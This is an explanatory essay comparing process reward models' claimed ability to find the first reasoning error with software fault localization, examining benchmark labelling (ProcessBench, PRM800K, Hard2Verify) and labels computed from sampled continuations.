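# Do process reward models find the first reasoning error? How to test the claim

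## Process reward models and software fault localization

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores the individual steps of a written solution, mostly in mathematics. A large language model works through a problem step by step, and the PRM gives each step a score between 0 and 1, high if the step looks sound and low if it looks wrong. Researchers use these scores to pick the best of many candidate solutions, to steer a search while the language model is still writing, and as a reward signal in further training. A drop in the score may also show where the reasoning went wrong, and several makers of PRMs have claimed that their models find the first error.

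Software engineers have worked on a closely related problem, called fault localization, for more than two decades. They build tools that rank the parts of a faulty program by how likely each is to contain the defect. They have had time to learn how to test such a ranking and how a test can mislead.

The following example, including its scores, is invented to illustrate the comparison. Five boxes hold 12 pens each. The owner gives away 15 pens and shares the rest equally among 3 friends. How many pens does each friend get? The correct answer is 15. A trace is a written solution divided into steps numbered from 0. A language model writes the trace below, and a PRM scores it.

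| Step | Text | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 boxes hold 5 × 12 pens | 0.95 |
| 1 | 5 × 12 = 50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 50 − 15 = 35 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 35 ÷ 3 ≈ 11.67 | 0.31 |
| 4 | Pens are whole, so each friend gets 11 | 0.12 |

The first error is the earliest step that is wrong given the problem and the steps before it. Here that is step 1, since 5 × 12 is 60, but step 4 has the lowest score.

### What a PRM computes

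In its basic form, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, call discriminative, a PRM takes in the problem x and the steps written so far, and puts out one number for the latest step t:

r(t) = σ( f(x, steps up to t) )

Here f is a neural network and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula does not include later steps, so the odd result of 11.67 pens two steps later has no effect on the 0.70 for "5 × 12 = 50".

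Researchers disagree about what a PRM's step score represents. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, define it as the probability that the step is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. They add that others define PRMs as value functions, which estimate the probability that the partial solution will eventually reach the right answer. The two probabilities can differ. In step 2, "50 − 15 = 35" is a valid subtraction, but a solution that contains it will probably not reach the right answer, 15. A low score for that step is therefore right if the score estimates value, but debatable if it estimates correctness.

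The older alternative is the outcome reward model (ORM), which gives one score to the whole solution. A working ORM would give the pens trace a single low score without showing where the error was. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, treats this difference between ORMs and process reward models as one of granularity, separate from the difference in format between numerical rewards and written critiques.

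PRMs and critic models differ partly in format. A critic model is a general-purpose language model that receives the problem, the complete solution and an instruction to name the step where it goes wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on 3,400 solutions in which human experts had marked the earliest error. Each model had to output a step number, or −1 for a solution with no error. On problems harder than those in the common training sets, the PRMs then available did worse than the critic models. Apart from any skill at arithmetic, a critic has the advantage of seeing the whole solution, so it can use a fractional number of pens at step 3 as evidence of an error at step 1.

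That distinction has since become less clear. Generative PRMs write a critique of a step before they score it, and BiPRM adds a second pass from right to left, so that later steps inform the scores of earlier ones. Anyone comparing how well these systems locate errors should check which steps each one had access to when it scored step 1.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim goes back to *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI study by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues. Human labellers judged the steps of model-written solutions, and the team released about 800,000 of these judgments as a dataset called PRM800K. The study justified collecting step labels as a way to help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a long effort caused a bad result. An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained only on whether a solution failed, so it has to infer where the failure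 began. On hard problems, most sampled solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so another "wrong" label adds little information. Step labels also give "the exact location of any errors that occur".

That phrase describes the training data, in which a human found the error and the label records its location. Whether the trained model finds errors in new solutions is a separate question. The paper illustrates this with a pair of solutions coloured by score, and the caption reports that the PRM "correctly identifies the mistake" in the bad one. The main results measure selection. The language model generates N solutions to a problem, the PRM picks one, and the researchers check its final answer. By this measure, the best PRM solved 78.2% of the test problems. Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, so the result doesn't depend on which step received which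 score. The pens trace gets about 0.015, and would get the same if the scores of steps 1 and 4 were swapped.

The researchers also had a steady supply of errors that their PRM had missed. To make the labelling worthwhile, they showed labellers solutions that the current best PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. They point out that the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these solutions.

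Later PRM developers measured localization directly. Gadetsky and colleagues at EPFL trained a PRM without human labels and tested it on ProcessBench. Its accuracy in identifying the first erroneous step was up to 15 percentage points higher than that of a baseline that used the same underlying language model as a judge. However, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that current PRMs, both discriminative and generative, often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. The training data is part of the explanation. A failed solution usually contains a run of correct steps before the first error, so correct steps outnumber incorrect ones even in failures. In PRM800K, only 14.2% of solutions end correctly, yet 73.1% of labelled steps are correct.

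The two results are compatible. A 15-point gain over a baseline still allows for many wrong steps with high scores, and 0.70 for "5 × 12 = 50" is the kind of score the second paper describes as a problem.

### Fault localization from passing and failing tests

In software, a fault is a defect in the code and a failure is the wrong behaviour it causes. Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2007), in *On the Accuracy of Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, put a third thing between them, the error, by which they mean an incorrect internal state of the running program. (The vocabulary is unlucky. The "first error" of a trace corresponds to the fault.)

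Their example is a function for sorting fractions, with a fault that makes it swap only the numerators. Given 4/1, 2/2, 0/1, it corrupts the list at the first swap, but later swaps happen to undo the damage and the list comes out correctly sorted. The test passes even though the program executed the faulty code.

Spectrum-based fault localization is a family of methods that rank a program's statements by how suspicious they are. A developer runs a suite of tests and records which statements each test executed and whether it passed. The tool gives a statement a higher suspiciousness score the more failing tests execute it and the fewer passing tests do, then lists the statements in descending order of score. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (Rezaalipour and Furia, 2023) compared four families of methods on 135 real faults and found that this one located faults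 most effectively.

Two formulas matter most. Write F for the number of failing tests in the suite and P for the number of passing tests. Write f and p for the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute the statement in question. Then:

Tarantula = (f/F) ÷ (f/F + p/P)

Ochiai = f ÷ √(F × (f + p))

For example, suppose a suite has ten tests, of which 2 fail and 8 pass, and both failing tests and one passing test execute statement A. For Tarantula, f/F is 2/2 = 1 and p/P is 1/8 = 0.125, so A's score is 1 ÷ 1.125 = 0.889. For Ochiai, it is 2 ÷ √(2 × 3) = 2 ÷ 2.449 = 0.816. These scores are used to rank statements and are not probabilities that A contains the fault. A statement that all ten tests execute scores 0.5 with Tarantula and 0.447 with Ochiai, so both rank A higher.

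The formulas can also disagree. Suppose only one of the two failing tests executes statement C, and no passing test does. Tarantula gives C a score of 1.0 and ranks it above A. Ochiai gives it 1 ÷ √(2 × 1) = 0.707 and ranks it below A. Abreu and colleagues explain that this happens because Ochiai takes into account the failing runs that did not execute a statement. If the program has a single fault, A is more likely to be faulty, since C cannot have caused the second failure.

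Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, demonstrate Tarantula on a 13-line program that should return the middle of three numbers. Line 7 assigns the wrong variable. The one failing test executes line 7, but so does one of the five passing tests. Some earlier methods discarded every statement that any passing test had executed, so they would have discarded line 7. Tarantula gives it a score of 0.83, the highest in the program.

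On a standard collection of small C programs with known faults, Abreu's team found that Ochiai was at least as accurate as the alternatives tested on every program, though a developer would still have had to inspect about 20% of the code on average. Rezaalipour and Furia note that many still treat Ochiai as the standard technique. *VoxelSBFL* (2026), which applies spectrum-based scoring to AI models that control robots, still presents the older Tarantula formula as its representative example.

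### How far the two problems match

A program statement corresponds to a reasoning step, a fault to the first error, and a failing test to a wrong final answer. The suspiciousness score can be one minus the PRM score. The steps in the pens trace then have suspiciousness scores of 0.05, 0.30, 0.38, 0.69 and 0.88, which rank them 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. Someone who checks the steps in that order reaches the true error, step 1, on the fourth attempt. Debugging research already has measures of how far down such a list the fault appears, and they can be applied to PRM scores without modification.

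The source of the scores does not carry over. A developer can run a program on a thousand inputs, and Tarantula and Ochiai get all their information from the contrast between passing and failing runs. A trace is one text in a fixed order, with no test suite. If we treat it as a single failing run, then F = 1, P = 0, and f = 1 for every step. Jones and Harrold count a fraction with a zero denominator as zero, so Tarantula gives every step 1 ÷ (1 + 0) = 1. Ochiai also gives every step 1, so all the steps tie under either formula. A PRM's scores must instead come from patterns learned in training from many other solutions, and debugging research offers no assurance about such scores.

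One can try to replace the missing test suite by solving the same problem many times. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, did this for systems in which several language-model agents work on a task together. They took a failed run, repeated the task many times, and used a language model to group steps that meant the same thing, since two runs rarely phrase a step identically. They then scored each action by how its occurrences were distributed across the runs, using a formula adapted from ones related to Tarantula. On a benchmark of 184 failed runs, the method identified the responsible action only 29.35% of the time, though it beat all 12 methods they compared it with.

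The pens trace illustrates a possible reason why this is hard. Suppose ten further attempts all reach the right answer of 15. Step 0 appears in every attempt and gets a Tarantula score of 0.5. "5 × 12 = 50" appears only in the failed attempt and gets 1. But "50 − 15 = 35" and every step after it also get 1, because they all depend on the wrong number, so steps 1 to 4 tie. Program statements that always run together can tie too, but a developer can often write a new test that executes one without the other. We can't do the same here, because no honest solution would contain step 2 of this trace without the 50 from step 1.

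Wrong answers are also poor substitutes for failing tests, because a solution can contain an error and still reach the correct answer. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found an erroneous step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest, olympiad-level set. The fraction-sorting program likewise made a mistake but produced the correct output. In software, this mostly adds noise to the statistics, and other tests make up for it. A trace has no other tests, so a researcher who relies on final answers to decide which traces contain errors will misclassify many of them.

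Fault localization also differs in that it starts after something has visibly failed. Abreu and his co-authors make error detection a precondition of their method. A PRM tested on ProcessBench must also detect whether a solution contains an error, since some of the solutions are entirely correct. It therefore needs a rule that turns a list of scores into either a location or "no error".

### Three claims in one

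"The PRM localizes the first error" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

The weakest claim is that the scores match a label. A person or procedure marks the first error in each trace, such as step 1 in the pens trace, and the location derived from the PRM's scores agrees with the mark in a good share of cases. ProcessBench accuracy and the improvement that Gadetsky and colleagues report are both evidence of this kind. The strength of this evidence depends on what the labels record. A PRM trained on labels that record whether a solution eventually came out right may match such labels very well, but it will still have learned to forecast outcomes.

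A stronger claim is that the score responds to the error itself. The largest drop in the example, from 0.62 to 0.31, comes between steps 2 and 3, where a fraction of a pen appears. A model could produce this pattern without checking the multiplication if it had learned to associate fractional pens with failed solutions. It could also do so by responding weakly to the wrong product at step 1 and more strongly as its consequences accumulated. The five scores fit both explanations, so distinguishing them would require changing the 50 to 60, keeping the wording the same, and checking whether the score of step 1 rises.

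The last claim is that the location is useful to someone. The record of fault localization should worry people who build PRMs on this point. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016) surveyed the field and found that software companies rarely use its techniques. Most evaluations had used small programs with one known fault each. Rankings had improved for years, but few studies had tested whether the tools helped developers debug real programs.

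The usefulness of a predicted location also depends on its purpose. A teacher marking the pens problem needs step 1, because that is what the pupil has to correct. A program that cuts off a failed solution and has the language model continue from the cut needs less precision. If the prediction is step 0, the program discards one correct line and loses almost nothing. If the prediction is step 3, it keeps the 50, so every continuation starts from the wrong number of pens.

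## Human labels for the first error

Researchers need to know where the first error is to test whether a PRM finds it. In the pens trace, anyone can locate it because 5 × 12 is not 50. With longer solutions to harder problems, someone has to read each solution and decide where the first error is. Software engineers also need to know true error locations, but they usually have a shortcut.

### Reading the fault off the repair

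Many debugging benchmarks consist of bugs from real projects that a programmer has already fixed. Researchers compare the program before and after the fix and take the changed lines as the location of the fault. Rezaalipour and Furia, who did this for their Python faults, describe the practice as customary. It works well when the programmer deleted or rewrote a line. If the fix only adds lines, no line in the faulty program was changed, so researchers need a convention for locating the fault. Rezaalipour and Furia include the existing line just before the insertion, which earlier studies had left out.

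*Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from find, a Unix program that searches for files. A user who asks for files less than two days old gets files exactly two days old instead. The cause is a function that reads the minus sign in the request and moves a pointer past it, so the sign is gone when the program calls the function again. The official patch adds one line to save the pointer's position and another to restore it, and changes no existing line. Engineers who debugged the program blamed the first call to the function, which the patch leaves as it was.

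Another correct repair does change the line, by passing a copy of the pointer into that first call. For 18 of the 27 bugs in the study, participants found at least one correct fix that differed in concept from the official one. Correct automated repairs can also differ from the reference fix. *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair*, a 2020 assessment of 16 repair tools, describes a bug that one tool fixed correctly even though its list of suspicious locations did not include the place the developer had fixed. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) compared language models' successful repairs of the same bug and found that a single reference patch missed some of the locations those repairs used.

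A bug fix can also include unrelated changes. *FixMiner* (2018) shows a patch that adds a warning about a browser failure and also corrects an unrelated typo. Under the usual rule, the typo counts as part of the fault. *FixMiner* cites a count in which 11% to 39% of bug-fixing changes contained unrelated edits. How much harm these edits do is less clear. *The Forgotten Role of Search Queries in IR-based Bug Localization* (2021) removed them by hand from its own data, but cites an earlier study that found their effect on measured performance negligible.

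None of this is available for a trace, since nobody has repaired it. Writing a corrected version wouldn't help much. If we change the 50 in step 1 of the pens trace to 60, then step 2 becomes 60 − 15 = 45, step 3 becomes 45 ÷ 3 = 15, and step 4 has no fraction left to round, so a comparison of the two versions would mark steps 1 to 4 as faulty. In a program, the lines after the repaired one can usually stay as they are, because they refer to variables by name and don't contain their values.

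So PRM researchers have to ask people where the first error is, and a study by Böhme and colleagues is some evidence that people can answer. Eleven professional engineers and one researcher spent a combined 29 working days on 27 real bugs in the command-line search tools find and grep. They pointed out the faulty statements, explained each bug and wrote a patch. The results form a benchmark called DBGBench. For most bugs, more than 75% of participants independently named the same location. Fewer agreed on the second most common location (between half and two thirds of participants, for the middle half of the bugs ranked by agreement), and fewer still on the third.

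The 75% is not a forecast for reasoning traces, though. Participants could name several places, and a typical agreed diagnosis covers ten statements in three or four separate stretches of code. They agreed that a certain line belongs in the explanation, which is easier than agreeing on the one line where the trouble starts. The study also gives a sense of how far repairs stray from diagnoses: only 69% of the submitted patches modified at least one statement in the agreed diagnosis. (Elsewhere the paper mentions "no overlap" between fault and fix locations, which is hard to square with its own count.)

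### The labelling of ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues took the problems for ProcessBench from four public datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, MATH contains competition problems, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH go up to olympiad level. Twelve open-weight language models wrote the solutions. The team chose 400 solutions for GSM8K and 1,000 for each of the other three datasets, 3,400 in all, with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers.

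Zheng and colleagues had to decide what counted as a step before anyone could look for errors. Language models tend to separate steps with blank lines, but some put one after every short remark and others write long paragraphs. The team removed all the line breaks and had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, put new ones in. The model also altered the text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the team dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

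The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an exam and a tutorial. An error could be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification. The annotators still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them the reference solution and answer and told them to keep checking every step.

It's fine for annotators to have information that the PRM lacks, because labels should rest on the best information available. But an annotator who has one correct solution at hand may mark the first departure from it as the first error, even if the departure is valid. For this reason, Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions from the PRM800K annotators and gave them only the final answers.

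Three experts labelled each ProcessBench solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, until three of them had given the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution, which happened to about 30% of solutions. The team also discarded a few solutions (under 1%) that had a wrong final answer but in which the experts found no error.

| Source of problems | Flawed solutions: first three experts agreed | Flawed solutions: five experts needed | Sound solutions: first three experts agreed |
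|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

Some of the gap between flawed and sound solutions is expected, because an expert who thinks a nine-step solution is flawed must also choose which of the nine steps has the first error. The middle column is more troubling. When a solution needed five experts, exactly three voted for the label and two voted for something else. This happened for more than a quarter of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions.

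The same figures give the rate at which a single expert matched the final label. Flawed Omni-MATH solutions took 3.79 votes each on average, and three of those votes agreed with the label, so the rate is 3 ÷ 3.79, or 79%. For GSM8K it is 87%. A model that gets more than 79% of those Omni-MATH locations right therefore agrees with the labels more often than the experts who produced them. The benchmark can't show whether such a model is better than the experts at finding errors or has learned the majority's habits.

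### The missing 30%

The percentages in the table cover only the solutions kept in the benchmark. If the 3,400 solutions are what remained after 30% were discarded, the experts labelled about 4,860. The first three experts agreed on about 2,240 of the solutions that were kept, which is 66% of the benchmark but only 46% of everything they labelled. The 46% is a rough estimate because the discard rate is approximate, but the agreement rate across all labelled solutions is certainly below 66%.

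Discarding solutions makes the answer key cleaner, which is a good trade for many purposes, but it limits what a ProcessBench score can be evidence for. The score measures how well a model locates errors whose location experts can agree on, not how well it does on the discarded solutions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may come from particularly hard problems, perhaps beyond the annotators' own abilities. Others may have had two defensible first errors. Low scores for both steps would then be correct, but the benchmark has no such cases left to test whether a PRM gives them.

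*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports annotator agreement without discards. In a pilot study, six annotators independently marked 18 solutions to hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step. The sample is small, and annotators may agree less on physics derivations than on olympiad proofs. Still, the result suggests that people find it much harder to locate an error than to detect one, and that a benchmark's labels can be reliable about whether a solution contains an error without being reliable about where it is.

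### Where a step begins and what counts as an error

Agreement in the physics pilot rises from 43.4% to 64.3% if we count judgments one step apart as agreeing. So about a fifth of all pairs of judgments differed by a single step, and some of these differences may have been mostly about where one step ended and the next began.

Merging the first two steps of the pens trace into "5 boxes hold 5 × 12 = 50 pens" moves the first error from step 1 to step 0, though the arithmetic is unchanged. Longer steps also make the test easier, because a random guess at the location of a known error is right one time in five with five steps and half the time with two. ProcessBench results therefore depend partly on how Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct segmented the solutions. Measuring how much would require labelling the same solutions under a second segmentation.

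Omissions make the first error hard to locate, as they do in debugging. Suppose a proof has to cover all whole numbers. Steps 0 to 2 deal with the even numbers, steps 3 and 4 draw a consequence from that, and step 5 concludes that the claim holds for every number, though the proof never covers the odd ones. *STEPS*, a 2026 training method in which a language model marks the errors, assigns an omission to the segment just before the gap, which is presumably step 2. The human annotators of Hard2Verify, a 2025 benchmark, had instructions to mark the last step of a proof that leaves out a case, which is step 5. A verifier that had learned one convention would get no credit on this proof under the other.

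Definitions also differ on weak justification. ProcessBench counts a step that lacks a necessary justification as an error, whereas Yeadon and colleagues don't count a plausible claim as false merely because its support is incomplete. The largest source of disagreement in their pilot was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then drops it. They decided to count false statements made during an attempt as errors, but not the failed attempt itself. Without such a rule, two careful readers could justifiably label the same trace differently.

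### PRM800K and Hard2Verify

The labels that Lightman and colleagues collected for PRM800K suit training better than testing. In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, labellers judged several alternative continuations at each step. This was slow, and the solutions often contained long runs of reasonable remarks that made no progress. In the second phase, labellers worked through complete solutions and stopped at the first step they marked negative.

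For a flawed solution, the data stops at the labelled error. It can't serve as a localization test in that form, because the first error is always the last step. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 complete solutions in PRM800K's test data that they considered usable for this purpose, all from the first phase.

A negative label in PRM800K also covers more than mistakes. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. Any computation in a positive or neutral step also had to be easy to verify, so a correct step that did too much algebra at once could be labelled negative. The "first error" in PRM800K is therefore the first step that a labeller found unacceptable.

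Quality control was more lenient than the labels themselves, because researchers marked the steps in each test solution that could reasonably be called incorrect, and there could be more than one. New labellers had to agree with these judgments at least 75% of the time on 30 problems before they could start, and the team removed people whose work later got worse. The 75% is an entry requirement, so it doesn't measure how often labellers agreed with each other on the real data.

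For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) chose 80 difficult problems from recent olympiads and similar contests. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proofs, and kept 200 of the responses. Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled all 1,860 steps. One annotator graded each response, and three rounds of review followed. Grading took 90 minutes on average and up to four hours, and the whole effort took more than 500 hours. Annotators had the official solutions and could use software and language models.

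Under the strict grading, a step that invokes a theorem has to state it correctly and meet its conditions, and a step that builds on an earlier error is wrong even if its own logic is fine. By that rule, steps 2, 3 and 4 of the pens trace are all incorrect. Counting steps that build on an error as wrong doesn't change which error comes first, but it would greatly change a score for judging every step.

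Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers, and most did badly. Like ProcessBench, they combined accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions into one score. At finding the first error, GPT-5 scored highest, with 69.7 out of 100. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a PRM, scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. The critic model Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5, down from 58.0 on ProcessBench, because it called nearly every solution correct.

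The figures for flawed solutions alone are more informative. GPT-5 flagged 93.7% of them as flawed but located the labelled first error in only 62.7%. The PRM flagged 78.0% and located the first error in 28.0%. GPT-5 was given different prompts for the two tasks, and deriving the first error from its step-by-step verdicts instead raised its combined score to 75.7. Most of the PRM's alarms were on flawed solutions, but in most flawed solutions it either raised no alarm or raised one at the wrong step.

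Pandit and colleagues describe the PRMs as well below random guessing, by which they mean a verifier that is right half the time on both flawed and sound solutions. That baseline is fair for detecting errors but far too high for locating them. The average response has more than nine steps, and a random guess among nine would be right about 11% of the time, so the PRM's 28.0% is poor but better than chance.

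It is hard to say why scores are so much lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench, because several things differ at once. The problems are harder, the stronger models' mistakes are probably subtler, and the grading is stricter about justification. The labels could also account for some of the drop. Hard2Verify carefully describes its review rounds but does not report how often annotators agreed, so it is unknown how many of GPT-5's error locations that were marked wrong a second team of experts would have accepted.

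### Checking the labels

The best reason to take that possibility seriously is an audit by Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Their method runs several checks on a proof and rejects it if any check reports a flaw. They looked at proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a set of olympiad proofs with human grades, that the method had rejected but the graders had given full marks. These rejections count as false alarms if the human grades are taken as correct.

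With GPT-5 as the checker, 9 of 20 apparent false alarms pointed to critical errors that the graders had missed, 9 pointed to minor slips, and 2 were nonsense. For Gemini 3 Pro, 8 of 10 pointed to critical errors. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 were nonsense. The apparent mistakes of a better verifier may therefore be more likely to come from errors in the labels.

These counts concern grades for whole proofs, not the positions of errors, and Huang and colleagues had an interest in finding that their method was better than it looked. They examined only one kind of disagreement, so the counts don't give an overall error rate. But if graders can miss a critical error, annotators can miss an early error and label a later one as the first. Exact-match scoring would then penalise a verifier for finding the true first error.

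Reference answers can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark, and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. In ProcessBench, a wrong reference answer would cause a solution to be marked wrong even though experts could find no error in it. The ProcessBench team sensibly discarded such cases, which were rare.

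No one appears to have published an independent re-annotation of ProcessBench. The nearest thing for PRM800K is a by-product of training a new PRM. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) gave PRM800K steps more detailed labels and then, to keep the data clean, dropped any step that a human had marked negative but the new labels showed as free of errors. An auditor would have examined those steps first, since either the human label or the new labels must be wrong.

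### What to publish with the labels

Most of these doubts would shrink if benchmark builders released more of the data they already have, especially each annotator's first choice, recorded before any discussion. For *CUADebug* (2026), a study of failures by AI agents that operate a computer, two researchers separately marked the step that caused each of 204 failures. They discussed only the cases they disagreed on, and their software saved each person's entries. Böhme and colleagues published every participant's raw response to every bug.

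Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement between annotators who worked independently. The annotators of *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for PRMs in logic and science, saw one another's conflicting labels and reasons and could change their minds over two rounds. This probably corrects oversights, but it also lets a confident annotator persuade a hesitant one, and the final label doesn't show which happened.

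High agreement on individual judgments can hide frequent disagreement within whole traces. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions that need several linked facts, pairs of annotators agreed on at least 95% of each kind of yes-or-no judgment, yet they disagreed about the soundness of at least one step in 22.9% of the responses. If two people agree on each step 97% of the time, independently of the other steps, they agree on all ten steps of a trace only 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% of the time. A benchmark for the first error should therefore report how often annotators agree on the first error.

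The label could be a set of acceptable locations, as in the quality-control problems for PRM800K. In the proof that omits the odd numbers, the set might be steps 2 and 5, and a verifier could get credit for choosing either. If the sets are too wide, a verifier could score well without locating errors precisely, so developers should report the exact-match score alongside the lenient one. With the individual votes available, they could also report accuracy separately for unanimous labels and for those that passed by three votes to two.

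ProcessBench discarded roughly 1,460 solutions, each of which several experts had already read. These solutions can't be scored right or wrong like the others, but a developer could check whether a PRM's low scores fall on the steps the experts disagreed about.

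## Labels computed from sampled continuations

Human labelling is slow, and training a PRM can take labels for hundreds of thousands of solutions, so many developers use a program to compute the labels. To label a step, the usual program has a language model finish the solution from that step several times and counts how often the final answer is right, without examining the step itself.

### How Math-Shepherd labels a step

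Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they gave a language model, which they call the completer, the problem and the solution up to and including that step. The completer wrote K endings, and a program compared each final answer with the known one. If c of the K endings are right, the two possible labels are:

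soft label = c ÷ K

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, otherwise 0

Wang and colleagues used K = 8 and labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly because these fit the standard software for training language models.

The first hard label of 0 would mark the first error if wrong steps never led to correct answers and the completer always reached the correct answer at least once from a correct step. The counts below, invented for the pens trace, violate the first condition.

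| Solution cut after | Right endings out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0: 5 boxes hold 5 × 12 pens | 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Step 1: 5 × 12 = 50 | 3 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Step 2: 50 − 15 = 35 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Step 3: 35 ÷ 3 ≈ 11.67 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Step 4: each friend gets 11 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

In three of the endings sampled after step 1, the model recomputes 5 × 12, gets 60 and reaches the right answer of 15. A single success gives a hard label of 1, so step 1 counts as correct and the "first error" moves to step 2, which is a valid subtraction. In two of the endings sampled after step 3, the model treats the fraction of a pen as evidence of an error and goes back to the multiplication.

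### A binary search for the first error

Eight endings for each of ten steps come to 80 endings per solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number with OmegaPRM, an algorithm that looks only for the first error. It cuts a failed solution in the middle and samples eight endings from there. If any ending is right, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. It repeats this until one step is left, so a solution with M steps takes about log₂ M rounds of sampling instead of M. OmegaPRM also stores the endings and searches the failed ones for errors the same way. With the same amount of computation, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from step-by-step sampling.

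The search works only if at least one sampled continuation reaches the right answer from every cut before the first error, and none does from any cut after it. Luo and colleagues state this assumption as "no false positives or negatives". To get closer to meeting it, they dropped problems that were too easy or too hard for their model.

The pens trace violates the assumption, so the result depends on where the search cuts first. If it first cuts after step 2, it finds no right endings, then cuts after step 1, finds three, and picks step 2. If it first cuts after step 3, it finds two right endings, takes steps 1 to 3 as sound, and picks step 4. Labelling every step would at least have revealed the odd pattern 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. Programmers who search a project's history this way for the version that introduced a bug can also pick the wrong version if a test passes by luck.

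### Success is not correctness

A weak completer causes the opposite mistake. Suppose a small model always overlooks the 15 pens that the owner gives away. From step 0, it computes 60, divides by 3 and answers 20 in all eight continuations. Step 0 is correct, but both its labels are 0, so the labeled first error comes one step too early.

Let V be the probability that the completer reaches the right answer from a given cut. The soft label is an estimate of V, and the hard label is 1 with probability

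1 − (1 − V)^K

Both labels depend on the step's correctness only through V, which also depends on the completer. If a correct step in a hard problem has V = 0.05, the hard label from eight endings is wrongly 0 in 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of cases. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the hard label is wrongly 1 in 34% of cases with 4 endings, 57% with 8 and 97% with 32. Sampling more endings therefore makes the hard label more accurate for the correct step but less accurate for the wrong one.

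A stronger completer has a similar mixed effect. The method would label every step correct if the completer always recovered from mistakes, and every step wrong if it never reached the right answer. It needs a completer that can reach the right answer from sound steps but not from unsound ones, and the same model may meet this condition on one problem and not on the next.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) says the underlying confusion is between correctness and value. Labels from sampled continuations suit a value model, which predicts whether a solution will succeed from a given step. Zheng and colleagues add that these labels depend so heavily on the model that writes the continuations that they may not suit steps written by other models.

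A continuation can also reach the right answer without correcting an error, because a second mistake cancels the first or the flawed step does not matter. ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues, found a wrong step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A right answer is therefore the weakest evidence that the steps are correct on the hardest problems, where human labels are also the most expensive.

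A developer who uses continuation labels as the answer key of a localization test therefore measures how well a PRM forecasts the completer's success.

### Agreement with human labels

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand to check their method. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four endings per step, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. Methods that match each step against reference solutions reached at most 75.6%. Agreement fell when they sampled more than four endings, and they attributed the drop to false positives. The formula above predicts this drop if the completer sometimes recovers from wrong steps.

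GSM8K is the easiest of the usual datasets, and agreement was well below 86% on harder problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K, whose problems come from MATH. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, and a coin toss for each step would give 50%. Size didn't help much. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. Wang's team had found that larger completers produced better labels, but they used easy problems and weaker models. Those models probably failed to finish correct work more often than they repaired mistakes.

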